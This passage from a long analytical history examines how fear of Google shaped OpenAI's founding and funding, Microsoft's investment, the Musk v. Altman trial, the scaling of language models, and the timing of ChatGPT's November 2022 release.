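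Bidding could do little to increase the number of experts quickly. A doctorate takes about five years, so a student who chose deep learning in 2013 because of the news from Lake Tahoe would have finished in about 2018. Until then the companies mostly competed for people who already worked on neural networks, and higher offers moved those people between employers or made them richer. High pay probably did attract more students eventually, and the far larger offers of 2025 may do the same. Those additional students would be the bidding's most lasting contribution to the pace of the field, but nobody has yet distinguished them from the students who came because neural networks had started to work.

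## How far did fear of Google create OpenAI and pay for large language models?

In May 2015, sixteen months after Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk about starting a laboratory. Altman, who then ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, thought that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" with about fifty of the best researchers and a nonprofit that would own the technology. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange. In December, Altman and Musk announced OpenAI with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who chose it over a large offer from Google.

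### Was the fear sincere?

Altman was asking for help from Musk, a rich man who had tried to buy DeepMind, so he may have chosen an argument to suit him. Musk's own messages are stronger evidence. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a list of the exhibits from Musk's later lawsuit, includes an email of November 2015 in which he proposed calling the laboratory Freemind, as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". When Brockman asked him in February 2016 how far to go in matching other companies' salaries, Musk told him to go higher, because otherwise they would "get whipped by Deepmind", and added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Musk was paying much of the bill, so he had a financial reason not to exaggerate the threat.

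Much of this fear was about Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, as well as Google, his employer. Musk wrote in 2018 that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis". Musk might still have worried if another company had owned DeepMind, but he would have had less reason to worry without Google's money behind it.

Fear of Google affected the funding OpenAI announced and the salaries it paid. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted them to announce $1 billion so that they wouldn't sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. On the day of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his recruits, and OpenAI soon raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. As with the earlier bidding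 for researchers, the extra pay bought no additional research, though it may have affected whose projects these people worked on.

If Musk had not feared DeepMind, Altman might still have started a research group at Y Combinator, but it would probably have been smaller and found it harder to recruit people like Sutskever from Google. Altman told Musk in a text message of February 2023, quoted by Fortune (2026), "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you". He was trying to placate an angry former partner and may have overstated Musk's role, but Musk did supply up to a third of the donations, and his name helped with recruiting. Musk might also have found another reason to start an AI laboratory, since he has rarely been content to leave an important technology to other people.

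### Why hurry to buy a big computer?

In December 2016 Musk told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake because "sense of urgency is not as high". This is one of the more trustworthy statements in the case, because he had nothing to gain by frightening Neuralink's staff about DeepMind.

OpenAI gives a different reason for seeking investors. It says that in early 2017 its founders began calculating how much computing AGI might need and realised that they would have to raise billions of dollars a year. Sutskever gave a similar account in court, testifying that the question of how to get a big computer was "the genesis of the for-profit conversations". According to The Ringer, the turning point was the success of OpenAI's Dota 2 player in August 2017, which persuaded the team that more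 computing would bring more progress.

Musk's complaint about urgency came slightly before this realisation, but he may have been leaning toward a company anyway. In November 2015 he had suggested an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit, because he thought Altman's plan to pay researchers partly in Y Combinator stock would confuse their incentives.

The technical argument for a bigger computer doesn't depend on competition. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that the oldest ideas about neural networks had been right all along and had needed modern hardware. He thought AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose their train of thought if they wait longer for a result. The size of the computer therefore limited what they could discover.

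But the same email contains a good reason to wait. Sutskever expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. He and Brockman thought the data centre they needed would alone cost about $100 million. If prices had stayed the same while speeds rose tenfold, they could have bought equivalent computing a year later for $10 million. A laboratory with no competitors would have had reason to buy immediately only if it valued a year's head start at more than $90 million. The hurry makes sense as an attempt to pre-empt Google, though impatience to see the result could also explain it. Hardware improved much more slowly than Sutskever expected, but he and his colleagues made their plans with his forecast in mind.

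### Who would control it?

By summer 2017 the founders agreed they needed a company that could take investment, and began to argue over who would run it. Altman testified that Musk first asked for 90 per cent of the shares (Taha, 2026, *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI*). In September Brockman and Sutskever proposed 51.2 per cent for Musk and 11 per cent each for themselves and Altman. Musk also wanted the right to appoint four directors, against three for the others, so that he would "unequivocally have initial control". He said this would change quickly as the board grew.

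On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that Musk had told them he didn't want to control the finished AGI, but the negotiation had shown that "absolute control is extremely important to you". He had insisted on being chief executive so that everybody would know who was in charge, even though he also said he hated the job. They shared his worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so they thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons had changed.

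Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote in a one-line reply the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and did not mention the title.

Fear of Google can't explain all of Musk's conduct. If stopping DeepMind had been his overriding aim, he had good reason to keep funding its most promising competitor even without a majority of the shares. Instead, in June he hired Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, for Tesla, his car company, remarking that "the OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me". In August, during the negotiations, he had his quarterly $5 million donation to OpenAI withheld. The following February he told Shivon Zilis, an adviser who kept him informed about OpenAI, that he would try to move three or four more of its people to Tesla.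 Musk may sincerely have believed that Tesla, with its billions in revenue, had a better chance against Google, but at each point he favoured the rival to Google that he would control.

Altman's motives are harder to determine. In August 2018 he told Musk that he did not plan to take any equity in the new company, and years later he said that he had never had any. The prospect of wealth from OpenAI shares therefore does little to explain why he wanted to lead the company. His co-founders asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals, and according to The Ringer he had once considered running for governor of California. Someone who wants influence or a place in history might well prefer leading the company to owning shares in it, but his co-founders' questions are weak evidence for any particular motive.

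Brockman was more explicit, writing in his journal in August 2017, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?", according to Local News Matters. Musk's lawyer presented this to the jury as a sign of greed. A few weeks later Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they would give up their equity and make themselves "easily firable" to keep working with him, and admitted that the prospect of a financial return had influenced their decisions. By November Brockman also wanted to beat Musk personally. After Musk doubted at a meeting that they could raise enough money, Brockman wrote that success would show Musk "we can outperform him even at something he's great at". Extracts published by OpenAI show Brockman moving within a single entry from tactics to resentment to moral doubts about "stealing" the nonprofit from Musk.

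The quarrel delayed the for-profit company by about eighteen months, from September 2017 to March 2019. It probably delayed the research less. In the same November entry, Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need no more than $150 million in 2018 and wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster".

The founders' refusal to give Musk control of OpenAI may have affected the direction of research more than its timing. Karpathy wanted OpenAI to attach itself to Tesla and help finish self-driving cars, whose profits would then pay for general AI. If the founders had accepted, Sutskever's team would have had strong reasons to spend the next few years working on cameras and steering. The refusal probably protected research on language, though nobody intended it to.

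### A forecast of certain failure

In January 2018 Karpathy sent Musk a chart of papers submitted to a leading deep learning conference. Google had 83, and the most active universities had 20 to 30 each. Musk forwarded it to the other founders within the hour and told them OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He left the board in February. In December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant without a dramatic change at zero, "Not 1%", and said it needed billions of dollars a year immediately.

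Musk seems to have believed his gloomy judgement. He had a motive for giving it in January, when he was about to propose a merger with Tesla, but he repeated it in November to Gabe Newell, the co-founder of the games company Valve, after he had left OpenAI and no longer had a merger to propose.

OpenAI did have far less money than DeepMind. Its tax returns show income of about $13 million in 2016 and $33 million in 2017, while Karpathy estimated that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing. In some patent race models, a firm this far behind gives up, which is roughly what Musk did. His former colleagues looked for more money instead. They were less impressed than he was by the count of papers, and they thought they knew what to do with a large computer. Altman replied in December that OpenAI had a good plan but was not carrying it out fast enough.

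In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. This let OpenAI offer a large company a share of the profits in return for its money. The first investors could earn up to a hundred times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

### Why Microsoft paid

Microsoft had been selling OpenAI discounted computing since 2016, and in 2017 Altman asked for much more. Sherwood News describes an email thread between August 2017 and January 2018 in which Microsoft's executives discussed discounts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, when OpenAI's main project was its Dota-playing AI. The Xbox division liked the idea of a partnership but would not cover the extra $35 million to $50 million in computing, according to PC Gamer. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, complained that Microsoft was renting out hardware at a discount and learning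 nothing from it. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical" that AGI was close.

The rival Scott worried about was Amazon. Windows Central reports his concern that OpenAI would take its business there, and he expected it to speak badly of Microsoft's cloud as it left. Microsoft still declined, and OpenAI rented computing for the Dota project from Google, GeekWire reports. Google, the company OpenAI's founders most feared, was thus willing to sell them computing they could use to compete with it.

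Eighteen months later Scott had changed his mind. *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an email exchange released through the US government's antitrust case against Google, discusses a language model called BERT. Google had published BERT's design, but Microsoft took about six months to copy it because its computing infrastructure was so poor. Google had already had the model for at least six months before that, so it had a year to put BERT into products and start on larger models. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just risen by ten percentage points. Scott wrote that he had been dismissive while the laboratories were competing at games, and that "that was a mistake". On closer inspection he had become "very, very worried", because Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

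On 12 June Nadella forwarded this to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, calling it a very good explanation of "why I want us to do this". In July Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI.

The dates don't support the claim in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) that the exchange would ultimately kick-start Microsoft's investment in AI. The Verge lists a text from April 2019 in which Altman asked Musk to talk about Microsoft's investment, and Altman had been working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft since the previous December. Nadella also wrote as if he had already made up his mind. The email is good evidence of why Nadella wanted the deal and how he justified it to the person in charge of the money, but poor evidence of what started the talks.

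Comparing 2018 with 2019 gives some idea of how much Google mattered, since the same executives were considering the same laboratory. Fear of losing OpenAI to Amazon did not persuade them to pay in 2018, but they agreed in 2019, after their company had struggled to copy Google's model. OpenAI's offer had also improved, however. In 2018 Altman was asking for a discount, while in 2019 he could offer a stake in the company, and OpenAI had shown in February that its GPT-2 model could write passable paragraphs. Scott's own explanation points to Google. He was trying to get his superiors to spend, so he had a reason to sound alarmed, but he also admitted his own misjudgement and that his company was incompetent at training a fairly small model.

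Nadella also expected the investment to improve Microsoft's own infrastructure. He told Scott that it was why Microsoft would make sure its infrastructure engineers delivered. A demanding customer like OpenAI would force them to build the machines that Microsoft needed for itself.

For Microsoft, fear of Google and the wish for profit were nearly the same thing, because it would lose customers if Google built a better search engine or email service. People Matters reports Nadella's testimony that Google had been Microsoft's main competitor in AI since buying DeepMind. By 2022 he was also worried about OpenAI, Microsoft's own partner. GeekWire quotes an email in which he said he did not want Microsoft to become IBM, which had helped make Microsoft powerful by choosing its software for the personal computer. Planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion in returns on about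 $13 billion invested, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The documents date from more than three years after the first investment, when ChatGPT was already a success, so they are weak evidence of what Nadella expected in 2019.

### What the 2026 trial decided

Most of these documents are public because Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft. He accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the charitable mission he had paid for, and Microsoft of helping them. In March 2018 Scott privately wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its plans, because he couldn't imagine they had meant to fund "a closed, for-profit thing", GeekWire reports. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found enough evidence about Microsoft's knowledge to let a jury decide what the company knew, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft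 Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

The nine jurors did not rule on the merits of Musk's claims. The verdict form first asked whether he had sued within the legal time limits of two and three years. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, they unanimously decided that he had not, and they answered only the questions about time limits (The Decoder, 2026). Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal, and OpenAI has since stated that the court affirmed the verdict.

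The court therefore did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise, or whether they wanted safety, money or power. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Axios that the motive was power (*In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*). He relied on the same emails as everyone else. Historians would have learned little about the speed of research even from a full verdict, because a founder can break a promise to a donor without speeding up research.

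### What the money made possible

OpenAI had chosen to work on language before Microsoft invested. In June 2018 it published GPT, which learned to predict the next word in thousands of books and could then adapt to other tasks with a little further training. Its most important component was the transformer, which Google had published a year earlier for anyone to use. In December Altman told Musk that the team was making fast progress on language and hoped to have a good dialogue bot the following year. GPT-2 followed in February 2019. OpenAI based its decision to continue working on language on results its researchers already had.

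The case for a much larger model became stronger in January 2020, when Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They measured the loss *L*, which is high when a model predicts the next word badly, for models trained with different amounts of computing *C*. When they chose the size of the model well for each budget, the loss followed

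*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

A hundred times as much computing therefore multiplies the loss by 100^(−0.05), or 0.79, a reduction of about a fifth. The improvement was predictable over a very wide range, so OpenAI's managers could estimate what a bigger budget would achieve before they spent it. This would have been a reason to spend more even if Google had not existed.

The result was GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with 3.1 × 10²³ operations on a cluster of chips that Microsoft provided. Each chip of the time performed very roughly 3 × 10¹³ operations a second on this kind of work. Training would therefore have taken about four months on 1,000 chips and twelve days on 10,000, the latter close to the seven to ten days that Sutskever considered ideal.

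OpenAI could probably have paid for GPT-3's final training run without Microsoft. One estimate puts the cost of that run below $6 million. The nonprofit had raised more than $90 million excluding Musk's contributions, and Altman told Musk in December 2018 that OpenAI had enough money for about two more years. OpenAI would have had more trouble finding thousands of well-connected chips in one place, paying for the earlier experiments and failures, and deciding to risk so much on one model. Amazon or Google might have rented it the machines. Without Microsoft's money, a model like GPT-3 might have come six months to a year later.

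Later models depended more heavily on Microsoft. In October 2020 Altman defended OpenAI's decision to give Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3's underlying code by telling Musk that there was "no way we can hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions". He was answering a critic who he knew was afraid of DeepMind, so he had a reason to cite competition with it. The billions were for GPT-3's successors, since GPT-3 already existed.

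### Would Google have done it anyway?

OpenAI was one of several developers that were building larger language models:

| Published | Model | Developer | Adjustable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT | OpenAI | 117 million |
| October 2018 | BERT (larger version) | Google | 340 million |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |
| August 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 billion |
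| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion |

Microsoft published its own model only eight months after Scott's email, and it was larger than any published before it. Either Scott had exaggerated how far behind the company was, or his warning had led it to give its engineers the resources they lacked.

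The largest published model grew about elevenfold between February 2019 and February 2020, with no contribution from OpenAI after GPT-2. At that rate, someone else would have reached GPT-3's size in early 2021, eight months after OpenAI did. Google's T5 used about a tenth as much training compute as GPT-3. If Google had increased the compute for its largest run fivefold a year, the pace of the leading language models since 2020, it would have matched GPT-3 in March 2021, ten months after OpenAI. At a threefold annual increase, it would have taken until late 2021, eighteen months after OpenAI.

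These calculations assume that the others would have carried on at the same speed without OpenAI, which is doubtful. Google's researchers made the smaller version of BERT the same size as OpenAI's GPT so that they could compare the two. They might have built BERT anyway, since a group at the Allen Institute for AI had already shown that a network trained on plain text could improve results on many language tasks. But OpenAI was already influencing Google's work in 2018, and fear of Google's model then led Microsoft to support OpenAI. By the end of 2020 DeepMind had trained Gopher, a language model larger than GPT-3. This is evidence that DeepMind was able to build such a model, and perhaps also that GPT-3 had given it a reason to.

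Google's managers also had less reason to take the same gamble. By 2019 they were using models like BERT to improve Search and to finish people's sentences in Gmail, and for those jobs a modest model that answered quickly was more useful than an enormous one that could write stories. OpenAI had no search engine to improve, and in June 2020 it began selling outside developers access to GPT-3 as a general-purpose tool for writing and answering questions. It later built ChatGPT on a descendant of that model. Without OpenAI, Google would probably have had similar technology a year or two later, but might have kept most of it inside its own products for considerably longer.

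OpenAI also trained the founders of its strongest competitor. Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, left in December 2020 and started Anthropic the next year with Daniela Amodei and several colleagues, including Kaplan, McCandlish and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei denied the common explanation that they left in protest at the Microsoft deal, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3. He said that he and his colleagues cared about safety and thought it more productive to pursue their own vision with people they trusted than to argue with someone else's. He has an interest in presenting the departure as a matter of principle, but his reasoning resembles that of Musk and Altman, who had also concluded that they could not leave such an important technology to the people already building it.

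At first Anthropic only moved experienced researchers from OpenAI to a new laboratory, and OpenAI must have lost something when they left. But Anthropic then raised its own money, hired its own staff and released models that OpenAI had to match. Altman had wanted somebody other than Google to build AI first. By 2021 fear of one dominant laboratory had helped to produce three serious ones, all competing with each other.

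## Why was ChatGPT released in November 2022, and what did it set off?

In the middle of November 2022, an OpenAI executive gave staff two weeks to release a chatbot. They had spent the year preparing GPT-4, a much stronger model that was nearly ready, and planned to launch it in early 2023 with a few chatbots so that people could try it. Instead, they updated an unreleased chatbot that ran on an older model and put it online as ChatGPT thirteen days after the instruction. The change of plan confused some of them, according to a New York Times column by Kevin Roose reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023).

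### An old model in a new form

OpenAI could have built something like ChatGPT months earlier. In January 2022 it had released InstructGPT, a language model that followed instructions better than its predecessors. OpenAI trained it by asking people to compare answers to the same request, then adjusting the model toward the kind they preferred. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), based on interviews with four of ChatGPT's makers, reports that they used almost the same method, with some conversations added. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, said that the models' scores on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially. His colleague Jan Leike said that outside developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year.

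According to Schulman, the added conversations made ChatGPT easier to use and better at working out what people wanted, which probably helped to make it popular. But staff told The Verge (*Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT*, 2024) that the idea for a chat interface came from a December 2021 project, and that much of the system existed before the two-week sprint. They spent much of the sprint trying to make the chatbot misbehave to find its weaknesses. A rumour in November could therefore change when OpenAI released the technology, but not when it was able to build it.

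### Why the hurry?

Roose's sources said some executives feared that rivals would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 came out. The executives also thought that feedback on an old model would help them improve the new one. The journalist Karen Hao, who has interviewed current and former OpenAI employees, identifies the rival as Anthropic and reports rumours inside OpenAI that it would soon launch a chatbot.

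Forbes gave another explanation in February 2023, which the programmer Willison (2025) quotes. OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to concentrate on tools for particular fields. Its leaders changed their minds in November because those tools had not caught on among staff and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had suddenly made generative AI popular.

Staff also told The Verge that they had argued about whether to wait for GPT-4 or a more polished product. Schulman had the deciding vote. He and Altman wanted an early release because they thought it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly.

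| Explanation | Why a chatbot? | Why an older model? | Why in two weeks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a rival's launch | The rival seemed to have one | GPT-4 wasn't ready | The rival might launch at any time |
| Wish to learn from users | Conversations reveal what people want | Its users' feedback could improve GPT-4 | GPT-4 was due within months |
| Failure of the alternatives | The other tools hadn't caught on | The chatbot already existed | No clear reason |

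Fear of a rival best explains the deadline. Staff cancelled their Thanksgiving plans to meet it, and a team that wanted only feedback could have taken another two weeks. If managers who feared a rival would set such a deadline 50 per cent of the time, and managers who wanted only feedback would set one 15 per cent of the time, then the deadline raises the probability that they feared a rival from even odds to 77 per cent. But managers who wanted feedback for GPT-4 also had a reason to hurry, because they needed it before GPT-4 was released. If that makes them 30 per cent likely to set such a deadline, the probability that they feared a rival is only 63 per cent.

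The reports about rivals add to this, and they pass the hoop test because Roose's sources say the worry came before the decision. A dated message ordering the launch because of the rumour would be a smoking gun, but neither Roose nor The Verge quotes one. The accounts also overlap, since The Verge takes its information about competitors from The New York Times, and Hao's anonymous sources may include some of Roose's. Staff who spoke on the record said more about learning from users than about competitors, but they were speaking for the company, which would prefer the launch to seem motivated by curiosity rather than fear.

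OpenAI's executives probably released ChatGPT because they feared that another company's chatbot would make GPT-4 look late. They can hardly have been trying to seize an enormous market. Most staff in an internal poll guessed that ChatGPT would attract 10,000 to 50,000 users, and the highest bet in a pool that Willison (2023) describes was 100,000. About fifty friends and relatives had tried the chatbot, and roughly a tenth of them used it every day. When OpenAI demonstrated a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022, hardly anybody paid attention. Releasing an old model took few resources, so even a modest fear of losing attention could have been enough reason to do it.

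The rumour probably set the date. Schulman and Altman already favoured releasing early, however, and without that belief they might have ignored it.

### The chatbot Anthropic held back

The rumour was half right. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) dates the first version of its chatbot, Claude, to the spring of 2022. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Anthropic*, selected partners and researchers could use it by late 2022, so people outside the company knew about it. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company had already decided not to release it.

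In *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, Amodei said he had delayed Claude's release to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he said, "but it's not totally clear-cut." NDTV reports that he gave the same reason on a podcast in February 2026, adding that ChatGPT had started the arms race anyway, so Anthropic could release Claude, which it did in March 2023. He thought the delay had "probably" gained the world a few months and had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

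These explanations all date from after ChatGPT's success, when a reputation for restraint was useful to Anthropic. The company gave a less dramatic account in March 2023, saying that it had given priority to safety research and had begun to offer Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. That passage does not mention an arms race. A launch might also have overwhelmed Anthropic, which had only about fifty employees in 2022. ChatGPT suffered frequent outages even though OpenAI had around 375 people and the use of Microsoft's data centres.

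Caution is still a credible reason for holding the product back. Anthropic could have launched to a limited number of customers, as start-ups often do, and the March 2023 statement also expresses a general wish not to speed up AI progress. A company that cared only about growth would have had little reason to withhold its best product from paying customers.

Amodei compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both betray. Restraint can influence a rival only if the rival knows about it. OpenAI's executives seem to have heard that Anthropic had a chatbot, but not to have heard or believed that Anthropic was holding it back. If Hao's account is right, Anthropic's silence helped start the race that Amodei wanted to avoid. Later attempts at restraint have relied more on public promises.

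### Why Google waited

Google had been able to build a conversational model for longer than either company. It introduced LaMDA, a language model trained on dialogue, in May 2021. The version it described in January 2022 had 137 billion adjustable weights, about a fifth fewer than GPT-3. From August 2022 Google let small groups try LaMDA in a few narrow demonstrations, but it did not offer the public a general chatbot. Two of LaMDA's researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google in 2021, and their start-up, Character.AI, opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022.

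Reputation was one reason for Google's caution. New Savanna's *Cage match in valley 2* (2023) quotes a New York Times investigation that found that fears of "rogue chatbots" and of economic and legal trouble had slowed the large technology companies. These fears had some basis, as Meta had to withdraw Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in November 2022 because it produced false research. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI told Heaven that errors caused more trouble for Google and Microsoft because people expect a search engine to be factual. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told employees that December that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because of the "reputational risk".

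Google's search business gave it another reason to wait. In 2022 Google took in about $162 billion from search advertising, or about five cents per search if outside estimates of roughly three trillion searches are right. Altman put the computing cost of an average ChatGPT conversation at "single-digit cents", and ChatGPT carried no advertisements. The comparison is rough because one conversation can replace several searches, but a popular chatbot could have taken much of the profit out of Google's main product. Arrow's replacement effect predicts that an incumbent will hold back an innovation that would replace its own profits.

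Google's response to ChatGPT helps separate these reasons from concern about safety. According to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023), the company's agenda changed in nine days. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. Kent Walker, its top lawyer, then had to persuade the executives who reviewed new technology to give up their usual caution.

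LaMDA can't have become much safer in nine days. But ChatGPT now threatened Google's search business whether or not Google released a chatbot, and the public had shown it would forgive a chatbot's mistakes. The reversal therefore suggests that worries about profit and reputation had held Google back more than safety had. Google's safety concerns may still have been sincere, because withholding a risky product does less good once people can get a similar one elsewhere. Anthropic reasoned in much the same way when it released Claude.

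### How far did the date move?

All three companies had a version of the technology well before they offered the public a general chatbot:

| Developer | Working system | General chatbot for the public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | LaMDA, May 2021 | Bard, March 2023 | 22 months |
| OpenAI | InstructGPT, January 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 10 months |
| Anthropic | Claude, spring or summer 2022 | Claude, March 2023 | 7–12 months |

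Finished products sat unused for less time than the gaps suggest. LaMDA in 2021 was probably a worse assistant than ChatGPT in 2022, and each developer improved its system in the meantime. But the gaps are long enough that a change of mind at any of the three companies could have shifted the date of the public's first good chatbot by several months.

If OpenAI had not heard the rumour, it would probably have kept to its plan and offered chatbots with GPT-4 in early 2023. It released GPT-4 on 14 March, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If the rumour changed the plan, it brought a popular chatbot forward by one to three and a half months. Without ChatGPT's success, GPT-4 might have come out sooner, because staff would have had less to deal with, or later, because OpenAI would have been under less pressure to follow it up. The public would also have started with a much stronger model, which might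 have surprised people even more.

Without OpenAI's chatbot, the delay would have been longer, most likely six months to a year. Anthropic was waiting for somebody else to go first, and Google had strong reasons to do the same. Character.AI was already public, but it mainly offered conversations with invented characters rather than a general assistant. Still, several companies had the necessary technology, and Anthropic would eventually have needed revenue from customers to fund larger models. If Anthropic had released Claude when Amodei was deciding whether to, the public would have had a comparable chatbot about three months before ChatGPT.

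### What followed

ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Two people who knew the figures told Roose that after two months it had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day. Many articles gave 100 million users instead. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, prefers the lower number because the higher one came from SimilarWeb, a company that estimates traffic partly from browser extensions. Even by the lower figure, ChatGPT grew much faster than Instagram, which took nearly a year to reach 10 million users.

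Google declared a "code red" and sped up work on many of its AI products. On 6 February 2023 Pichai announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, although the public could not use it yet. The next day Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot that used an early form of GPT-4. Satya Nadella told an interviewer that he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance".

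An advertisement for Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which astronomers had taken with a different telescope in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February, when journalists reported the mistake, and Google employees complained on an internal message board that the announcement was "rushed". Investors may have been reacting to Bing as well as to the error, and the shares recovered within a few months. Google had announced Bard before customers could use it and one day before Microsoft's event, which is hard to explain without the rivalry between the two companies.

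Bard opened to the public in March, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* concludes that ChatGPT probably pushed others to release their systems. In it, Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, calls the result "a race to the bottom" and worries that companies are releasing products before anyone fully understands them. According to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*, China's technology giants also rushed to build chatbots.

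ChatGPT's success deepened an existing disagreement at OpenAI. Hao told Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, that employees who wanted to sell products took ChatGPT as proof of how much they could achieve. Others saw people misusing it and concluded that the company should slow down. Hao traced the board's brief dismissal of Altman in November 2023 to this split, but said that nobody outside the board knew exactly why it had acted.

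The launch probably affected later capabilities through investment. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI, much of it as computing. Anthropic, which had been trying to raise $300 million that winter, raised $450 million in May, and in September Amazon promised it up to $4 billion. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in generative AI, such as language models and image generators, at about $25 billion in 2023, up from roughly $3 billion the year before. Total private investment in AI fell slightly in the same year, so investors were shifting money toward generative AI rather than investing more in AI overall. Technology companies spent much larger sums on their own data centres later.

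### Would any popular chatbot have done the same?

A chatbot could have these effects only if it was good enough to become popular. Meta's BlenderBot had flopped in August 2022, and developers had used OpenAI's earlier models for almost a year without alarming Google. ChatGPT was free, easy to use and would discuss almost any topic. Claude might also have succeeded if Anthropic had found enough computing power to run it.

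Some of what people attribute to ChatGPT was already under way. Newspapers reported in October 2022 that Microsoft and OpenAI were in advanced talks about more funding, so ChatGPT didn't start those talks, though it may have increased the sum. Jordi Ribas, who led the work on Bing, wrote that OpenAI had shared its next model, GPT-4, with Microsoft that summer, and he called it "game-changing". Even without ChatGPT, Microsoft would almost certainly have put GPT-4 into Bing at some point in 2023. Investors had also begun to back generative AI after the success of image generators. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, raised $101 million in October 2022.

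Google's alarm depended much more on a popular chatbot coming from outside the company, but it did not have to be OpenAI's. Pichai would have had the same reason to worry about Claude, or about a Bing that ran on GPT-4. Without ChatGPT, Bing might have caused the code red a few months later. If Google had launched LaMDA first, Microsoft would have had to defend its own search engine, and it already had GPT-4 to respond with.

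Any chatbot that attracted tens of millions of people would probably have set off the rush of money into start-ups, because investors had not expected so large an audience. OpenAI's launch affected who received the money more than whether investors spent it. It gave OpenAI a lead with consumers that Amodei thinks Anthropic could have had, and it gave Microsoft a chance to sell OpenAI's models through its cloud business. If Anthropic had launched Claude in the summer of 2022, Google and Microsoft would probably have entered the race about three months earlier, with Anthropic as the start-up investors most wanted to fund.

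## How does rivalry now affect spending, release dates and secrecy?

ChatGPT had few competitors in its first months. Developers now release strong models so often that customers rarely wait long for a better one. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured how quickly older models lose sales as a result.

Zhang and colleagues took their data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers rent models from almost every company and can switch between them by changing one string of text in a program. They used archived web pages and the marketplace's data service to reconstruct weekly sales of 358 model versions between February 2024 and October 2026. Each version has fixed weights, so its capability doesn't change after release. They counted a version as frontier if, at its release, it was in the top tenth for capability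 among the versions on sale.

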